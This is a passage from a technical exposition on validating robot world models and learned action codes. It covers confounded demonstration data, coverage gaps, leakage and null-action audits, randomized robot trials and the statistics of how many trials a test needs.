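$$p(s' \mid h, a) = \int p(s' \mid h, a, x)\; p(x \mid h, a)\, dx$$

The two expressions differ only in the last factor. If demonstrators chose $a$ using only $h$ and chance, then $p(x \mid h, a) = p(x \mid h)$ and the expressions are equal. In the grip example, 50% of all objects are heavy, but 90% of the objects that received a strong grip are heavy. That difference accounts for the gap between 17.5% and 27.5%.

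The derivation does not require the camera to show $x$. Suppose the operators worked remotely, could not feel the weight, and chose grips by habit. The weight would still be hidden, but the drop rates in the logs, 17.5% and 35%, would be correct. The model could not predict which objects would fall, but it would rank the grips correctly. Yang and colleagues note that failing to observe the full state creates uncertainty, but creates confounding only if unrecorded information also influenced the choice of action.

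This gives a validator a more manageable question, because a recording almost never shows everything that affects the outcome but may well contain everything the operators knew. To check, the validator can look for information the operators had that the recording may lack, such as force feedback in the controls, sounds, a second camera or instructions from a colleague. Internet video probably fails this test much of the time, since people feel the weight of what they pick up and video doesn't record it.

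The result covers a single step, so a planner that searches ten steps ahead needs the conditions to hold at every step.

### Earlier forms of the mistake

A related problem in imitation learning is that extra information can make an imitator worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a driving policy that can see the brake light on the dashboard. The light comes on whenever the human driver brakes, so the policy can learn to brake when the light is on rather than when someone steps into the road. The paper's remedy is to intervene, either by letting the policy act or by asking the expert what to do.

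*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) examines a version of this problem that affects sequence models, such as language models. When such a model generates an action and then conditions on it, the action counts as evidence about the world, as if a knowledgeable demonstrator had chosen it. The paper calls the resulting errors delusions and proposes treating the model's own actions as interventions.

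A planner can make this error from its second step on if its world model receives the codes already tried. Suppose it tries the strong grip first and then considers swinging the arm quickly. In the logs, 90% of objects held in a strong grip are heavy, so the model predicts the swing's effect on a heavy object. But the planner chose the grip without knowing the weight, so the object still has a 50% chance of being heavy.

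### When the data lack the alternative

Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that missing coverage and hidden confounding are separate failures. With either one, two environments can produce identical logs but respond differently when someone sets an action. Fixing one may leave the other in place. If the operators had used the strong grip on every heavy object, recording the weights would remove the confounding, but the logs would still contain no examples of a weak grip on a heavy object.

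Some robot models first predict a future and then infer the action that goes with it. Yu shows that an ideal model of this kind, trained and used in the standard way, reproduces the demonstrators' behaviour just as direct imitation does. To compare actions, an engineer has to rearrange its two parts:

$$p(s' \mid h, a) = \frac{p(s' \mid h)\; p(a \mid h, s')}{p(a \mid h)}$$

The denominator is the coverage of action $a$. If demonstrators never took it, the formula divides zero by zero.

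A neural network still outputs a prediction in that situation, but the prediction may just reflect the usual behaviour. If demonstrators always lifted the cup once the gripper had closed on it, the model may predict that the cup rises even when a planner tests an action that keeps the gripper still.

*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested how world models trained on four simulated tasks handle such gaps, using eight variants with the same physics but different goals. Statistical checks confirmed that each part of the state and each action was familiar from training, although many combinations were rare. In the base task Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose. In Avoid-T, it must reach a corner without touching the block. Antigoal requires pushing the block away from the target, and Stack-T requires placing it over the target with the opposite rotation.

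The table gives planning success for three models that work from images and one predictor that receives the true positions and angles.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | Predictor with true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 84.7% | 84.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Avoid-T | 27.3% | 85.3% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Antigoal | 56.7% | 50.7% | 42.0% | 81.3% |
| Stack-T | 46.0% | 32.0% | 40.7% | 70.7% |

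LeWorldModel and DINO-WM did very badly at Avoid-T, which only requires moving through empty space. But the predictor given the true state succeeded every time after training on the same kind of biased demonstrations, so narrow coverage alone doesn't explain the failures, which must come partly from how the two models encode unfamiliar arrangements of familiar objects. The Sensorimotor World Model also did well at Avoid-T. Its training includes recovering the action from consecutive encodings, which may help it retain the action's effects.

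All four models did worse on Antigoal and Stack-T, which require pushing the block in new ways, than on Push-T. Even with the true state, prediction error over five environment steps was 52 times the Push-T error on Antigoal and 476 times on Stack-T. These ratios are so large partly because the Push-T error was tiny.

Nam and colleagues tested directly whether models ignored actions. They held the state constant, replaced the recorded action with a fixed set of alternatives, and measured how much the model's internal representation changed. The representation changed less in regions where the goal had tightly constrained the demonstrators' behaviour. They note that a prediction with low sensitivity to the action can still be correct, because some actions have little effect. The models in these tests received real actions rather than learned codes.

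Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, relate this problem to the amount of information in the data. They score a model by how much better it predicts the next state when it receives the action, and prove that the score cannot exceed

$$I(A; S' \mid S)$$

the information that actions and next states share once the current state is known. If a demonstrator takes one action 99% of the time in some state and another 1% of the time, this is at most 0.08 bits, compared with up to 1 bit for an even split. Strictly, the bound applies when the test actions follow the same policy as the data. It doesn't rule out a model that generalizes to other actions, but it shows how little a narrow dataset rewards a model for using its action input.

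### What the remedies cost and what they allow

| Remedy | Cost | What the planner may then rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Record what demonstrators knew | Extra sensors and new recordings | Effects estimated from ordinary operation, if no other unrecorded cue influenced the choice |
| Randomize the action | Some deliberately worse choices | Average effects in the states the trials reach, whatever the demonstrators knew |
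| Compute worst-case bounds | No new trials, but good actions may look too risky | A limit on how bad an action can be, often without a ranking |
| Run labelled probes, which set chosen commands and record the results | A small number of robot trials | Answers for the commands and states tried |

**Recording what demonstrators knew.** If the logs include each object's weight, an analyst can calculate drop rates for heavy and light objects separately and then average them over all objects:

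$$P(\text{drop} \mid do(\text{strong})) = 0.5 \times 30\% + 0.5 \times 5\% = 17.5\%$$

Recording what the operators responded to is easy if someone plans for it before recording starts, but usually impossible for old video. If the operators also responded to slippery surfaces, recording only the weight doesn't remove the bias from slipperiness. Each combination of weight and grip must also occur often enough to estimate the grip's effect. Among 1,000 lifts, only 50 would be of heavy objects in a weak grip.

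If the grip is randomized by a coin flip, the choice cannot depend on weight, slipperiness or anything else, including causes nobody has thought of. With 100 random lifts per grip, the expected difference in drop rates is 17.5 percentage points with a standard error of about 6, so the better grip would usually be clear. The robot would drop about 53 objects during the experiment, while the operators would have dropped about 43 in the same number of lifts. Those ten or so extra drops could be unacceptable with surgical instruments or hot liquids.

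Random actions also have to reach the relevant states. In a simple four-room grid, Bateman and colleagues found that random exploration was the best way to collect data when episodes could start anywhere, but did much worse from a fixed start. In simulated block-pushing, random exploration did not lastingly improve the model's predictions of the pusher's position.

The paper's method, AIM, seeks out transitions whose outcome reveals which action the robot took, especially in states that are rare in the existing data. On rollouts of a weak imitation policy, adding 500 such episodes to 3,000 expert episodes raised the share of the pusher's pixels that the model predicted correctly from 27% to 49%. Using 300,000 expert episodes instead raised it only to 28%. The advantage was mostly in predicting the pusher. For the block, the two datasets did about equally well, and the larger expert dataset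 did better on a test where the agent pushed the block away from its goal. All results come from simulation.

**Worst-case bounds.** Without new data, one can still ask how bad an action might be. The operators used the strong grip on half of the objects and dropped 27.5% of those. The logs don't show how many of the remaining objects they would have dropped with a strong grip, so that share could be anything from 0% to 100%. The overall drop rate for the strong grip therefore lies between

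$$0.5 \times 27.5\% + 0.5 \times 0\% = 13.75\% \quad\text{and}\quad 0.5 \times 27.5\% + 0.5 \times 100\% = 63.75\%$$

For the weak grip, the range is 7.5% to 57.5%. The true values, 17.5% and 35%, lie inside these ranges, but a planner that minimizes the worst case would wrongly choose the weak grip. When demonstrators chose between only two actions, ranges of this kind always overlap, so they cannot establish which action is better.

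Bounds are more useful when the demonstrators' behaviour leaves little doubt about one option. In *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Bo and Zhang (2026) built a task with a short corridor beside lava and a longer, safe detour. The demonstrator could sense the wind and paused in the corridor when it was dangerous, so almost every logged forward move there ended well. A learner that couldn't sense the wind copied the shortcut and reached the goal only 51% of the time. Their method, CauCRL, assumes that moving forward ends badly wherever the demonstrator might have waited. It took the detour in every test and succeeded 92% of the time, although the detour takes about 39 steps instead of 13. In a maze with hidden swamps, success rose from 35% to 100%.

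Huang and colleagues prove that the exact worst-case estimate never overstates the chance of reaching the goal. The trained system only approximates that estimate, using examples of bad outcomes from non-expert behaviour. For continuous actions it also needs a smoothness assumption, because a demonstrator almost never takes exactly the action in question.

**Labelled probes.** A few well-chosen trials can settle questions that logs alone cannot. Suppose operators always press a cabinet's left button, which opens the cabinet half the time. The right button might always work or never work, and the logs would be the same in both cases. However a planner using only these logs divides its choices between the buttons, its success rate in one of the two cases will be at least 25 percentage points below the best possible. Pressing the right button once reveals which case is real. Yu proves a general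 version of this result for a family of two-action environments, where some worst-case loss is unavoidable with logs alone but one informative intervention can eliminate it.

Real effects are noisier, so probes need repetition, and it helps to know where to spend them. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, calculate how many clips an action lacks. With $n$ clips from a given kind of state, $k$ candidate actions and an action that appears in a share $p$ of the clips, the shortfall is

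$$n \left( \frac{1}{kM} - p \right)$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $M$ is the largest weight that the engineer is willing to give a clip to compensate for its rarity. With 10,000 clips, eight actions and a maximum weight of 10, each action should appear in 125 clips. An action that appears in 50 therefore needs 75 more.

In a simulated tabletop task, regret was scaled so that the best available action scored 0 and a random one scored 1. When 5% of the clips departed from the demonstrator's default action, giving rare clips more weight reduced regret from 0.25 to 0.17 without new data. At 0.5%, reweighting made no difference and regret stayed near 0.73. Collecting 300 new clips where coverage was missing reduced it to 0.29, compared with 0.38 for 300 clips from the usual policy. But in a simulated ball-kicking task, reweighting helped even at 0.5%, so the point at which it stops working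 depends on the task.

Kim and colleagues assume no hidden confounding. Reweighting the operators' logs would give the two grips equal influence on training, but 90% of the objects in a strong grip would still be heavy, and the predicted drop rate would still be 27.5%. New clips help with confounding only if the robot or a random draw chooses the grip. If the operators choose it by feel, the new clips have the same bias as the old ones.

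Probes can also produce outcomes that a careful demonstrator avoided. In a maze with falling rocks, the demonstrator crossed only when it was safe, so the logs contained no collisions. Huang and colleagues added forced crossings that overrode the demonstrator's decision to wait. CauCRL then reached the goal 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the standard method trained without those crossings. CauCRL had both pessimism and the extra trials, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

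## Testing a code by setting it

A labelled probe measures what a command does. To validate an action code, someone also has to set the code, let the decoder issue its command, and compare the result with the forward model's prediction. Robot time is expensive, so it makes sense to look first for faults that appear without a robot. These tests run roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

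| Test | Procedure | A pass shows | A pass cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still frames | Give the inverse model the same frame twice. | "Nothing happened" has a code of its own, near zero. | That codes for real movements are right |
| Null action | Set that code, or a zero command, in the forward model. | The model adds no movement of its own. | That other codes produce the right movement |
| Copied action | Infer a code from one video and set it in another scene. | The predicted movement carries over. | That a robot could make that movement there |
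| One code, many states | Set the same code from many starting frames. | The predicted effect is consistent. | That the effect is real |
| Many codes, one state | Replace the code and keep the frame. | The forward model uses the code. | That it uses the part about the action |
| Recovered commands | Estimate commands from real and predicted transitions. | Both reflect commands in the same way. | The effects of commands nobody recorded |
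| Randomized trials | Set random codes on the robot from matched states. | The predictions hold for those codes and states. | Other states, or long sequences of codes |

### Still frames and shifted frames

An inverse model that receives the same frame twice should output a code that means nothing happened. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, ran this check on DreamDojo, a world model trained on large amounts of human video and then adapted to robots. Its codes are vectors of 32 numbers, and the code for a repeated frame should be close to zero. They also retrained the latent action model as CD-LAM and audited both versions.

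| Check | Input | Ideal | DreamDojo | CD-LAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still frames, relative length of code | The same frame twice | About 0 | 0.527 | 0.043 |
| Still frames, absolute length of code | The same frame twice | About 0 | 3.119 | 0.226 |
| Sideways shift, relative length | A frame and a copy moved 3 pixels sideways | About 0 | 0.536 | 0.096 |
| Vertical shift, relative length | A frame and a copy moved 3 pixels vertically | About 0 | 0.529 | 0.064 |
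| Scene outweighs action | Pairs of codes from labelled clips | 0 or less | 0.151 | 0.014 |

Relative length is the code's length divided by the typical length for an ordinary transition, and the figures in the first four rows are medians. In DreamDojo, a motionless scene gets a code about half as long as a typical action's. A planner that used the zero vector to mean "stay still" would therefore be choosing some other action. The 3-pixel shifts imitate a slight camera movement, and DreamDojo gives them codes about as long as those for repeated frames.

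The last row compares two cosine similarities, which are 1 when two codes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In DreamDojo, clips of different actions from the same recording had an average similarity of 0.283, while clips of the same action from different recordings averaged 0.132, so a shared scene made codes more alike than a shared action did. In CD-LAM, the similarity for shared actions was almost unchanged at 0.131, so the improvement came from removing the influence of the scene.

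CD-LAM's training adds three terms. The first weights errors on hands, robots and handled objects 50 times as heavily as errors on the background. The second pulls together the codes of clips that share a verb, such as "pour" or "open", and pushes other pairs apart. The third, called calibration, limits the code's capacity and penalizes long codes for repeated frames. Two of the audit's checks therefore measure nearly what training rewarded. The shifted frames are better evidence because none of the three terms involves them.

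### Null actions and copied movements

In the next tests, which use the forward model, Wei and colleagues kept the starting frame and replaced only the action. The predicted arm should stay still when the new action is a zero command. If the action is copied from another video, the predicted arm should move as the arm or hand did in that video.

They measured the error by tracking points on the arm or hands and on the objects being handled. For each point, they took the displacement since the first frame, found the closest displacement in the reference video, and averaged the differences in pixels, in both directions. Image quality would have been a poor substitute, since it explained only 14% of the variation in this error. However, the measure ignores where the points are, so a model that raised the left hand instead of the right by the same amount would have an error close to zero.

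DreamDojo comes in two sizes, with 2 and 14 billion parameters. These are the average errors in pixels:

| Action given to the model | DreamDojo 2B | CD-LAM 2B | DreamDojo 14B | CD-LAM 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes inferred from the same video | 34.00 | 19.63 | 40.29 | 29.87 |
| Codes copied from another video | 42.74 | 33.81 | 50.27 | 33.22 |
| Recorded robot commands | 12.63 | 8.24 | 11.11 | 7.73 |
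| Robot commands copied from another video | 24.36 | 22.55 | 24.82 | 21.11 |
| Zero command | 10.71 | 5.03 | 9.36 | 2.18 |

With codes from the same video, CD-LAM reduced the error by 42% in the smaller model and 26% in the larger one. With recorded robot commands, the reductions were 35% and 30%. The comparison with codes is cleaner because the models being compared had the same amount of extra training on the same video. For robot commands, Wei and colleagues compared the released DreamDojo with a pipeline that also had a new adapter, so the codes may not account for the whole reduction. In that pipeline, the larger model needed only about 4,000 adaptation updates to match DreamDojo's result after 50,000, not counting the 3,000 updates of earlier retraining.

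Given a zero command, the smaller DreamDojo predicted 10.71 pixels of movement, nearly as large as its error in following real commands. A planner using it would get predictions of movement whatever action it chose. The null test requires a still scene, because if a cup is already rolling across the table, a good model should predict that it keeps rolling when the robot does nothing.

Results with copied commands improved least, by 7% and 15%, and CD-LAM's error with them was still 2.7 times its error with recorded commands. This may be partly unavoidable because the same command can move an arm by a different number of pixels from a different starting position. But a planner also tries actions in scenes where nobody recorded them, so the copied-command row is closer to planning than the row with the best results.

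Wei and colleagues then removed each training term in turn, in a separate set of runs:

| Training | Response to a sideways shift | Error in following commands |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.133 | 17.23 |
| Without extra weight on hands, robots and objects | 0.134 | 18.40 |
| Without grouping by verb | 0.134 | 19.07 |
| Without calibration | 0.637 | 16.10 |

Removing calibration made the codes respond almost five times as strongly to a shifted frame, but the forward model followed commands slightly better. Removing the grouping by verb did not change the response to shifts, but the forward model followed commands less well. A good audit of the inverse model is therefore weak evidence that the forward model will follow commands, and a bad audit does not prove that it won't.

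### One code in many scenes

Garrido and colleagues tested whether codes keep their meaning when moved between videos. They inferred codes from video A, set them in an unrelated video B, inferred codes again from the predicted version of B, and set those in A. If the codes keep their meaning, the final prediction should still match A. Prediction error rose by a factor of only 1.03 to 1.34.

Quantized codes had the lowest ratios, 1.03 to 1.07, but they had also done little to improve predictions. A forward model that didn't use its codes at all would get a perfect ratio of 1.00.

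The codes also depended on position in the frame. When Garrido and colleagues took the code of a man walking left and set it in a video of two people, only the person in the matching part of the frame began to walk. The code seems to move whatever is in that part of the frame to the left. For a robot, such a code could lift the cup when the gripper is on the left of the frame and do something else when it is on the right. A test that always starts with the gripper in the same position would miss this.

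Ayalew and colleagues measure consistency more directly. They group transitions that share a recorded command, set each transition's code in the group's other starting frames, and compare the prediction error there with the error in the code's original frame. A leakage score of 0 means that codes work as well in the other frames as in their original ones, and a code that copied the next frame would score 1. They also replace each inferred code with one drawn at random from the dataset. If the predictions hardly get worse, the forward model is barely using the codes.

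They ran both tests on several systems, including their own, CLAW. CLAW's world model also learns to predict the next frames from the code alone, while the inverse model is trained to make that prediction fail. The table shows results for Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, with the loss of accuracy again in decibels. AdaWorld limits continuous codes by adding noise.

| System | Loss of accuracy with random codes | Leakage | Planning success |
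|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 9.14 dB | 0.42 | 47% |
| AdaWorld | 0.15 dB | 0.01 | 53% |
| CLAW without the second task's pressure | 2.47 dB | 0.05 | 27% |
| CLAW | 8.31 dB | 0.28 | 68% |

CLAW leaked more than the version without that pressure, but its predictions depended much more on the codes, and its plans succeeded far more often. Even together, the two scores do not predict planning success well. AdaWorld's predictions hardly depended on its codes in this game, but its plans succeeded about as often as LAPO's.

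The leakage score also assumes that transitions should be grouped by recorded command, but Ayalew and colleagues note that commands and visible effects can differ. A player who presses "left" against a wall doesn't move. The inverse model will probably give that transition a code meaning "no change", which predicts badly for a player in the open. This raises the leakage score even if the code contains nothing about the background.

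When someone copies a robot's action into a new scene, only the arm's movement should carry over. In CLAW's transfers, the gripper followed the path from the source video, while the objects moved differently because they started in different places. A validator who required the objects to move as before would reject a good model.

### Why two leakage tests disagree

Garrido and colleagues also spliced videos together, so that the inverse model received frames from two unrelated scenes in succession. If the code could hold the whole next frame, the forward model would predict the new scene as easily as any other frame. Instead, prediction error rose 2.0 to 2.5 times, and they concluded that none of their models could pass the whole next frame through the code. Lee and colleagues, however, found substantial leakage in their swap experiment.

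The tests differ in how much information the code would have to carry. After a scene cut, it would have to carry an entire new picture. In the swap, the movement stayed the same and only the robot's appearance changed, which takes much less information. A code can easily be too small to carry a new picture but large enough to carry a change in the robot's appearance.

The scoring differs too. Lee and colleagues compared each prediction with both the true next frame and the altered one to see which it resembled. Garrido and colleagues used the ratio of the error after a cut to the error in an uncut video, but partial leakage may not show up in that ratio. With their tightest limit on sparse codes, the error was 0.28 without a cut and 0.66 with one. With the loosest limit, it was 0.20 and 0.50. The ratio hardly changed, but the fall from 0.66 to 0.50 suggests that looser codes carried more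 of the new scene across the cut. Their pictures also show more of the new scene as capacity grows, although the quality is extremely poor.

The models also had little in common. Garrido and colleagues trained theirs on varied internet video to predict the features of a frozen vision network, while LAPA predicts pixels. Garrido and colleagues suggest that varied data makes copying harder to learn. Neither paper ran both tests on one model, so it is unclear how much these differences matter.

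The two findings are compatible because codes may be unable to copy a whole frame and still carry parts of it. Those parts can mislead a planner, so the better validation test changes only what should not matter and scores the prediction against both possible outcomes. Garrido and colleagues caution that even if a model copies the next frame when a test leaves it no other way to predict, it may not do so in ordinary clips. This caution applies to both experiments.

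### A changed input is not a changed world

Replacing a code while holding the frame fixed is an intervention on a neural network. It shows how the network's predictions depend on the code, but it does not measure what a robot's command does. Similarly, tests of a racing game's controls can establish that the car stands still when nobody touches them, that the wheel works on every track, and that left differs from right. The game could pass all of these tests and still have the wrong friction on wet roads.

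Garrido and colleagues took the code for a man moving left and set it in a video of a ball in flight. The predicted ball stopped in the air and then moved left. The transfer succeeded, but no command sent to a robot across the room would have that effect on a ball.

Some of these tests do use real video as a reference. Wei and colleagues compare predictions under recorded commands with what actually happened. But those are logged transitions, which can be confounded and have gaps in coverage. If operators used the strong grip mostly on heavy objects, a model that had learned the misleading drop rates would score well.

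The same limit applies to planning with an adapter. Garrido and colleagues gave their planner a starting picture and a picture from three steps later, and let it search for real commands that would lead from one to the other. They ran 64 such episodes with clips from 16 videos of a robot arm. The error was the difference between the total planned movement and the total recorded movement, summed over three axes:

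| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Codes limited by noise, tightest limit | 0.49 m |
| Codes limited by noise, loosest limit | 0.10 m |
| Quantized codes, larger table | 0.14 m |
| World model trained on real commands (V-JEPA 2-AC) | 0.15 m |
| Best world model trained on real commands | 0.05 m |

This is good evidence that an adapter can connect commands to codes learned from internet video. But no arm carried out the plans, and the task was to reach a position without grasping anything. A plan scored well if it matched the operator's commands. The codes with the smallest planning error did not give the most accurate predictions through the adapter, so a validator who picked a model by the accuracy of its predicted video could miss the one that plans best.

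### Recovering commands from transitions

An easy way to bring real outcomes into the comparison is to check whether predicted transitions reflect commands as recorded ones do. In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a small network to recover the command from the encoded frames before and after a real transition, and another to recover it from the real first frame and the predicted next one. They test each network on both kinds of transition, which gives four errors.

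The error on real transitions shows whether different commands leave distinguishable traces in the model's encoding. In a simulated task with a robot arm and cubes, ranking many models by this error and by planning success gave a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.50 for ordinary prediction loss. The test took 3 to 5 seconds per model once the encoded transitions were stored, while running the planner in the simulator took minutes to hours.

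Good recovery from predicted transitions turned out to be less reassuring. The forward model receives the command as an input, so it can write the command into its prediction in a form that real transitions do not share. Chen and colleagues produced this fault deliberately by rewarding models for making commands easy to recover, either from real transitions or from predicted ones:

| Training | Error on real transitions | Error on predicted transitions | Planning success |
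|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.37 | 0.37 | 74% |
| Rewarded on real transitions | 0.16 | 0.15 | 84% |
| Rewarded on predicted transitions | 0.34 | 0.11 | 78% |

The last model has the lowest error on its own predictions, but its planning results are much less impressive. In several models trained this way, a network that recovered commands almost perfectly from predictions did far worse on real transitions. The fault did no visible harm on two simpler tasks. Garrido and colleagues' loop could in principle have the same problem, because it infers codes from predicted frames. A forward model and an inverse model that train together might come to rely on the same signals, even if those signals never occur in real video.

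A combined score, which also penalized poor transfer from real to predicted transitions, ordered 99% of pairs correctly when their success rates differed by more than 5 percentage points. That figure is somewhat inflated because Chen and colleagues fitted the score's one adjustable weight on the same task. When they used the same weight to compare models from two different families, accuracy was 69%.

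All these models received real commands. With learned codes, a validator could set a code, use a network trained on real labelled clips to infer a command from the predicted transition, and compare it with the command the decoder would issue. If the prediction looks like "lift" and the decoder returns "push", the validator can find the fault without using a robot.

### Can a measure of error find known faults?

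A score is useful only if it gets worse when the model is wrong, and for a real robot nobody knows in advance where the model is wrong. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses ten simulated systems with known correct coarse models, including a gas of particles, a gene network and the 6502 processor used in early home computers. The researchers broke the coarse models or their connection to the detailed ones in known ways, then checked which of more than thirty published measures gave worse scores.

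Measures based on matching outputs, sensitivity to inputs or shared information did not reliably separate good models from bad ones. Measures that compared the results of interventions on both levels did best. In six further experiments with deliberately subtle faults, only one family of measures, causal abstraction error, detected all six. It averages the difference between the summarized result of a detailed intervention and the coarse model's prediction.

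Even this measure missed two of the six faults without an extra check. A coarse model usually leaves out some variables on the assumption that they don't matter, and Méloux and colleagues disturb those variables to see whether the result changes. One of the missed faults was a hidden confounder, and the faulty model's score stayed near zero. For the cup-lifting robot, the equivalent check means changing what the code's description omits, such as how full the cup is or how slippery the gripper has become.

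They sampled interventions in two ways, which correspond to the two designs for connecting codes to commands. The first starts with a coarse setting and draws a detailed intervention that carries it out, much as a decoder turns a code into a command. The second draws a detailed intervention and works out which coarse setting it amounts to, as an adapter does. Neither was always better. In the gene network, starting from the coarse setting exposed one fault after 25 to 30 interventions, and starting from the detailed intervention took longer.

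About 30 interventions were enough in most systems, but rare faults took more. In one series of tests, the coarse model was wrong only when the first number in a list was the smallest. With $\ell$ numbers this happens once in $\ell$ lists, and reliable detection took about $2.5\,\ell$ interventions. Detecting a fault that affects a fraction $p$ of cases generally takes a number of trials proportional to $1/p$, regardless of the model's size.

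These results support interventional testing, but a robot laboratory cannot copy the method directly. Méloux and colleagues could intervene on any variable in the system and compare repeated scores for a faulty model with scores for a correct one. Only two of the ten main systems had omitted variables to disturb, so most of the evidence for disturbing them comes from the small experiments. The measure is also an average, so a rare but serious error may barely change it.

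### Setting the code on the robot

Simulators offer a middle step, because they can restore a starting state exactly and a failed grasp breaks nothing. Ayalew and colleagues used the decoder's commands to run their plans on simulated objects. In a pushing task, plans succeeded 64% of the time with CLAW's full training and 17% without the adversarial pressure. When a whole plan fails, the fault may lie with a code, the decoder or the search. Setting one code at a time separates these possibilities. Simulated friction and contact still differ from real friction and contact, so the final test must be on the robot.

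The test starts from the written specification for each code, which fixes what counts as a trial and how much error is tolerable. It can then run as follows:

1. Freeze the world model and the decoder.
2. Choose starting states that cover the range in the specification, such as light and heavy cups at several positions.
3. Reset the scene to one of these states, take a picture, and store the forward model's predictions for every code.
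4. Let a computer draw the code at random, after the reset.
5. Send the code through the decoder, log the command, and measure the outcome with sensors that the world model does not use.
6. Reset to the same state and draw again from the remaining codes. When all of them have run, move on to another state.

Randomizing the order matters because laboratory conditions change over time as gripper pads wear down, motors warm up and daylight shifts. If code 3 ran in the morning and code 5 in the afternoon, the effect of worn pads could look like an effect of code 5. Drawing the code after the reset prevents the person placing the cup from taking more care for a code they expect to fail. As with the randomized grips, the draw also rules out confounding.

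The draw should include trials in which the robot does nothing. If the cup moves in 4% of those, something other than the robot is moving it, and the model should not attribute that movement to a code.

A random draw also makes it easy to check that codes have any effect. Suppose the robot runs codes 3 and 5 once each from ten starting states, and the cup rises every time with code 5 and never with code 3. If the choice of code made no difference, each state would have at most a one in two chance of giving this result, and the probability that all ten would give it is at most $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1%. This shows that the choice of code has an effect, but not that the forward model predicted it correctly.

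The laboratory compares predicted and measured outcomes separately for each code and state. Suppose the model predicts that code 5 holds the cup 95% of the time, and the specification allows an error of 5 percentage points. The gripper holds the cup in 118 of 120 trials with light cups and 104 of 120 trials with heavy cups. The combined rate of 92.5% is within the allowed error, but the rate for heavy cups is 86.7%, more than 8 points below the prediction.

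Averages can hide errors within a state as well. If a command raises the cup 10 cm half the time and leaves it on the table otherwise, the average height is 5 cm, where the cup never ends up. A forward model trained on squared error tends to predict this average, often as a blur. The prediction can match the average exactly and still be useless for choosing a shelf. A diffusion model can sample many futures, so the laboratory can compare the whole distribution of predicted heights with the measured distribution.

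### How many trials

The simplest case is a code that never fails during the test. The calculation is the same as for the labelled clips: with a true failure rate of $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one for which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

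The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. Sixty trials without a failure therefore bound the failure rate at about 5%. A bound of 1% takes about 300 such trials, and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

Other questions need very different numbers of trials:

| Question about one code in one kind of state | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| Is the failure rate below 5%, if no trial fails? | 59 |
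| Is it below 5%, if one trial fails? | 93 |
| Is it below 1%, if no trial fails? | 299 |
| Does the light grip, which really holds 40% of cups, contradict a prediction of 78.5%? | About 20 |
| What is a success rate near 78.5%, to within 5 points either way? | 260 |
| What is it to within 2.5 points either way? | 1,038 |

Refuting a bad prediction takes far fewer trials than confirming a good one. If the predicted success rate of 78.5% were right, 20 trials would produce 12 or fewer successes less than 5% of the time. With the light grip, they would do so 98% of the time. Twenty trials per code are therefore a sensible first round, and only the codes that pass need the longer test.

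Confirming that an error is within 5 points takes more than 260 trials, because with 260 the margin of uncertainty is itself 5 points. With 1,038 trials the margin is 2.5 points, so the code passes if the measured rate is within 2.5 points of the prediction.

The laboratory has to choose in advance how many trials to run. Suppose it plans 59 trials, sees one failure, and decides to continue to 93. Each rule is sound by itself, but a code with a true failure rate of 5% now has two chances to pass, so it passes about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

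Testing many codes raises a similar problem. Eight codes with two kinds of cup make 16 combinations, and if all of them had failure rates right at the limit, the chance that at least one would wrongly pass would be 56%. To keep that chance below 5%, each combination needs 113 trials without a failure, or 1,808 in total. At one minute per trial, that is about 30 hours of robot time for a single position on the table.

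The arithmetic also assumes that the trials represent the situations the robot will meet. Sixty clean lifts of one mug are evidence only about that mug, but if each lift uses a different mug, drawn at random from the kitchen where the robot will work, the results support a claim about all the mugs in that kitchen. Varying the trials is often the easiest way to improve the test, because it doesn't require more of them.

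Even a thorough test of this kind covers codes one at a time, from states that someone set up. After the first step of a plan, the robot is in whatever state that step produced, perhaps holding a tilted cup that no reset included. With eight codes, there are 64 possible two-step sequences, which would take 3,776 trials to test at 59 each, and testing every longer sequence is impractical. A laboratory can test only the sequences that matter most, the ones the planner would choose.

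## From wrong codes to wrong decisions, and checking plans against outcomes

An error in a single code can grow as the plan gets longer, and the planner can favour plans that look good partly because of the model's errors.

### How errors build up over a plan

Suppose a code has its intended meaning 95% of the time, and a plan sets 20 codes in a row. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 codes are right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. For 95% of these plans to be fully correct, each code would have to be right 99.74% of the time.

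How much this matters depends on whether the robot can recover from a wrong step. If it takes a new picture after every step, and a wrong step only undoes one step of progress, a 20-step task takes about 22 steps on average. If every wrong step instead drops and breaks the cup, the robot completes the task 36% of the time.

The mistakes may also cluster. If the code is always right in 95% of kitchens and always wrong in the rest, 95% of plans are fully correct, but taking new pictures doesn't help in the remaining kitchens.

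Small errors in position can grow too. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the error after $n$ steps by

$$\Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1})$$

where $\Delta$ is the error of one step and $K$ is the most by which one step can stretch a small difference between two states. With an error of 1 mm per step, the bound after 20 steps is 20 mm if $K = 1$, 57 mm if $K = 1.1$ and 9 mm if $K = 0.9$. A block that turns away from the finger pushing it has a $K$ above 1, while a cup sliding into a fitted holder has a $K$ below 1.

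### The simulation lemma

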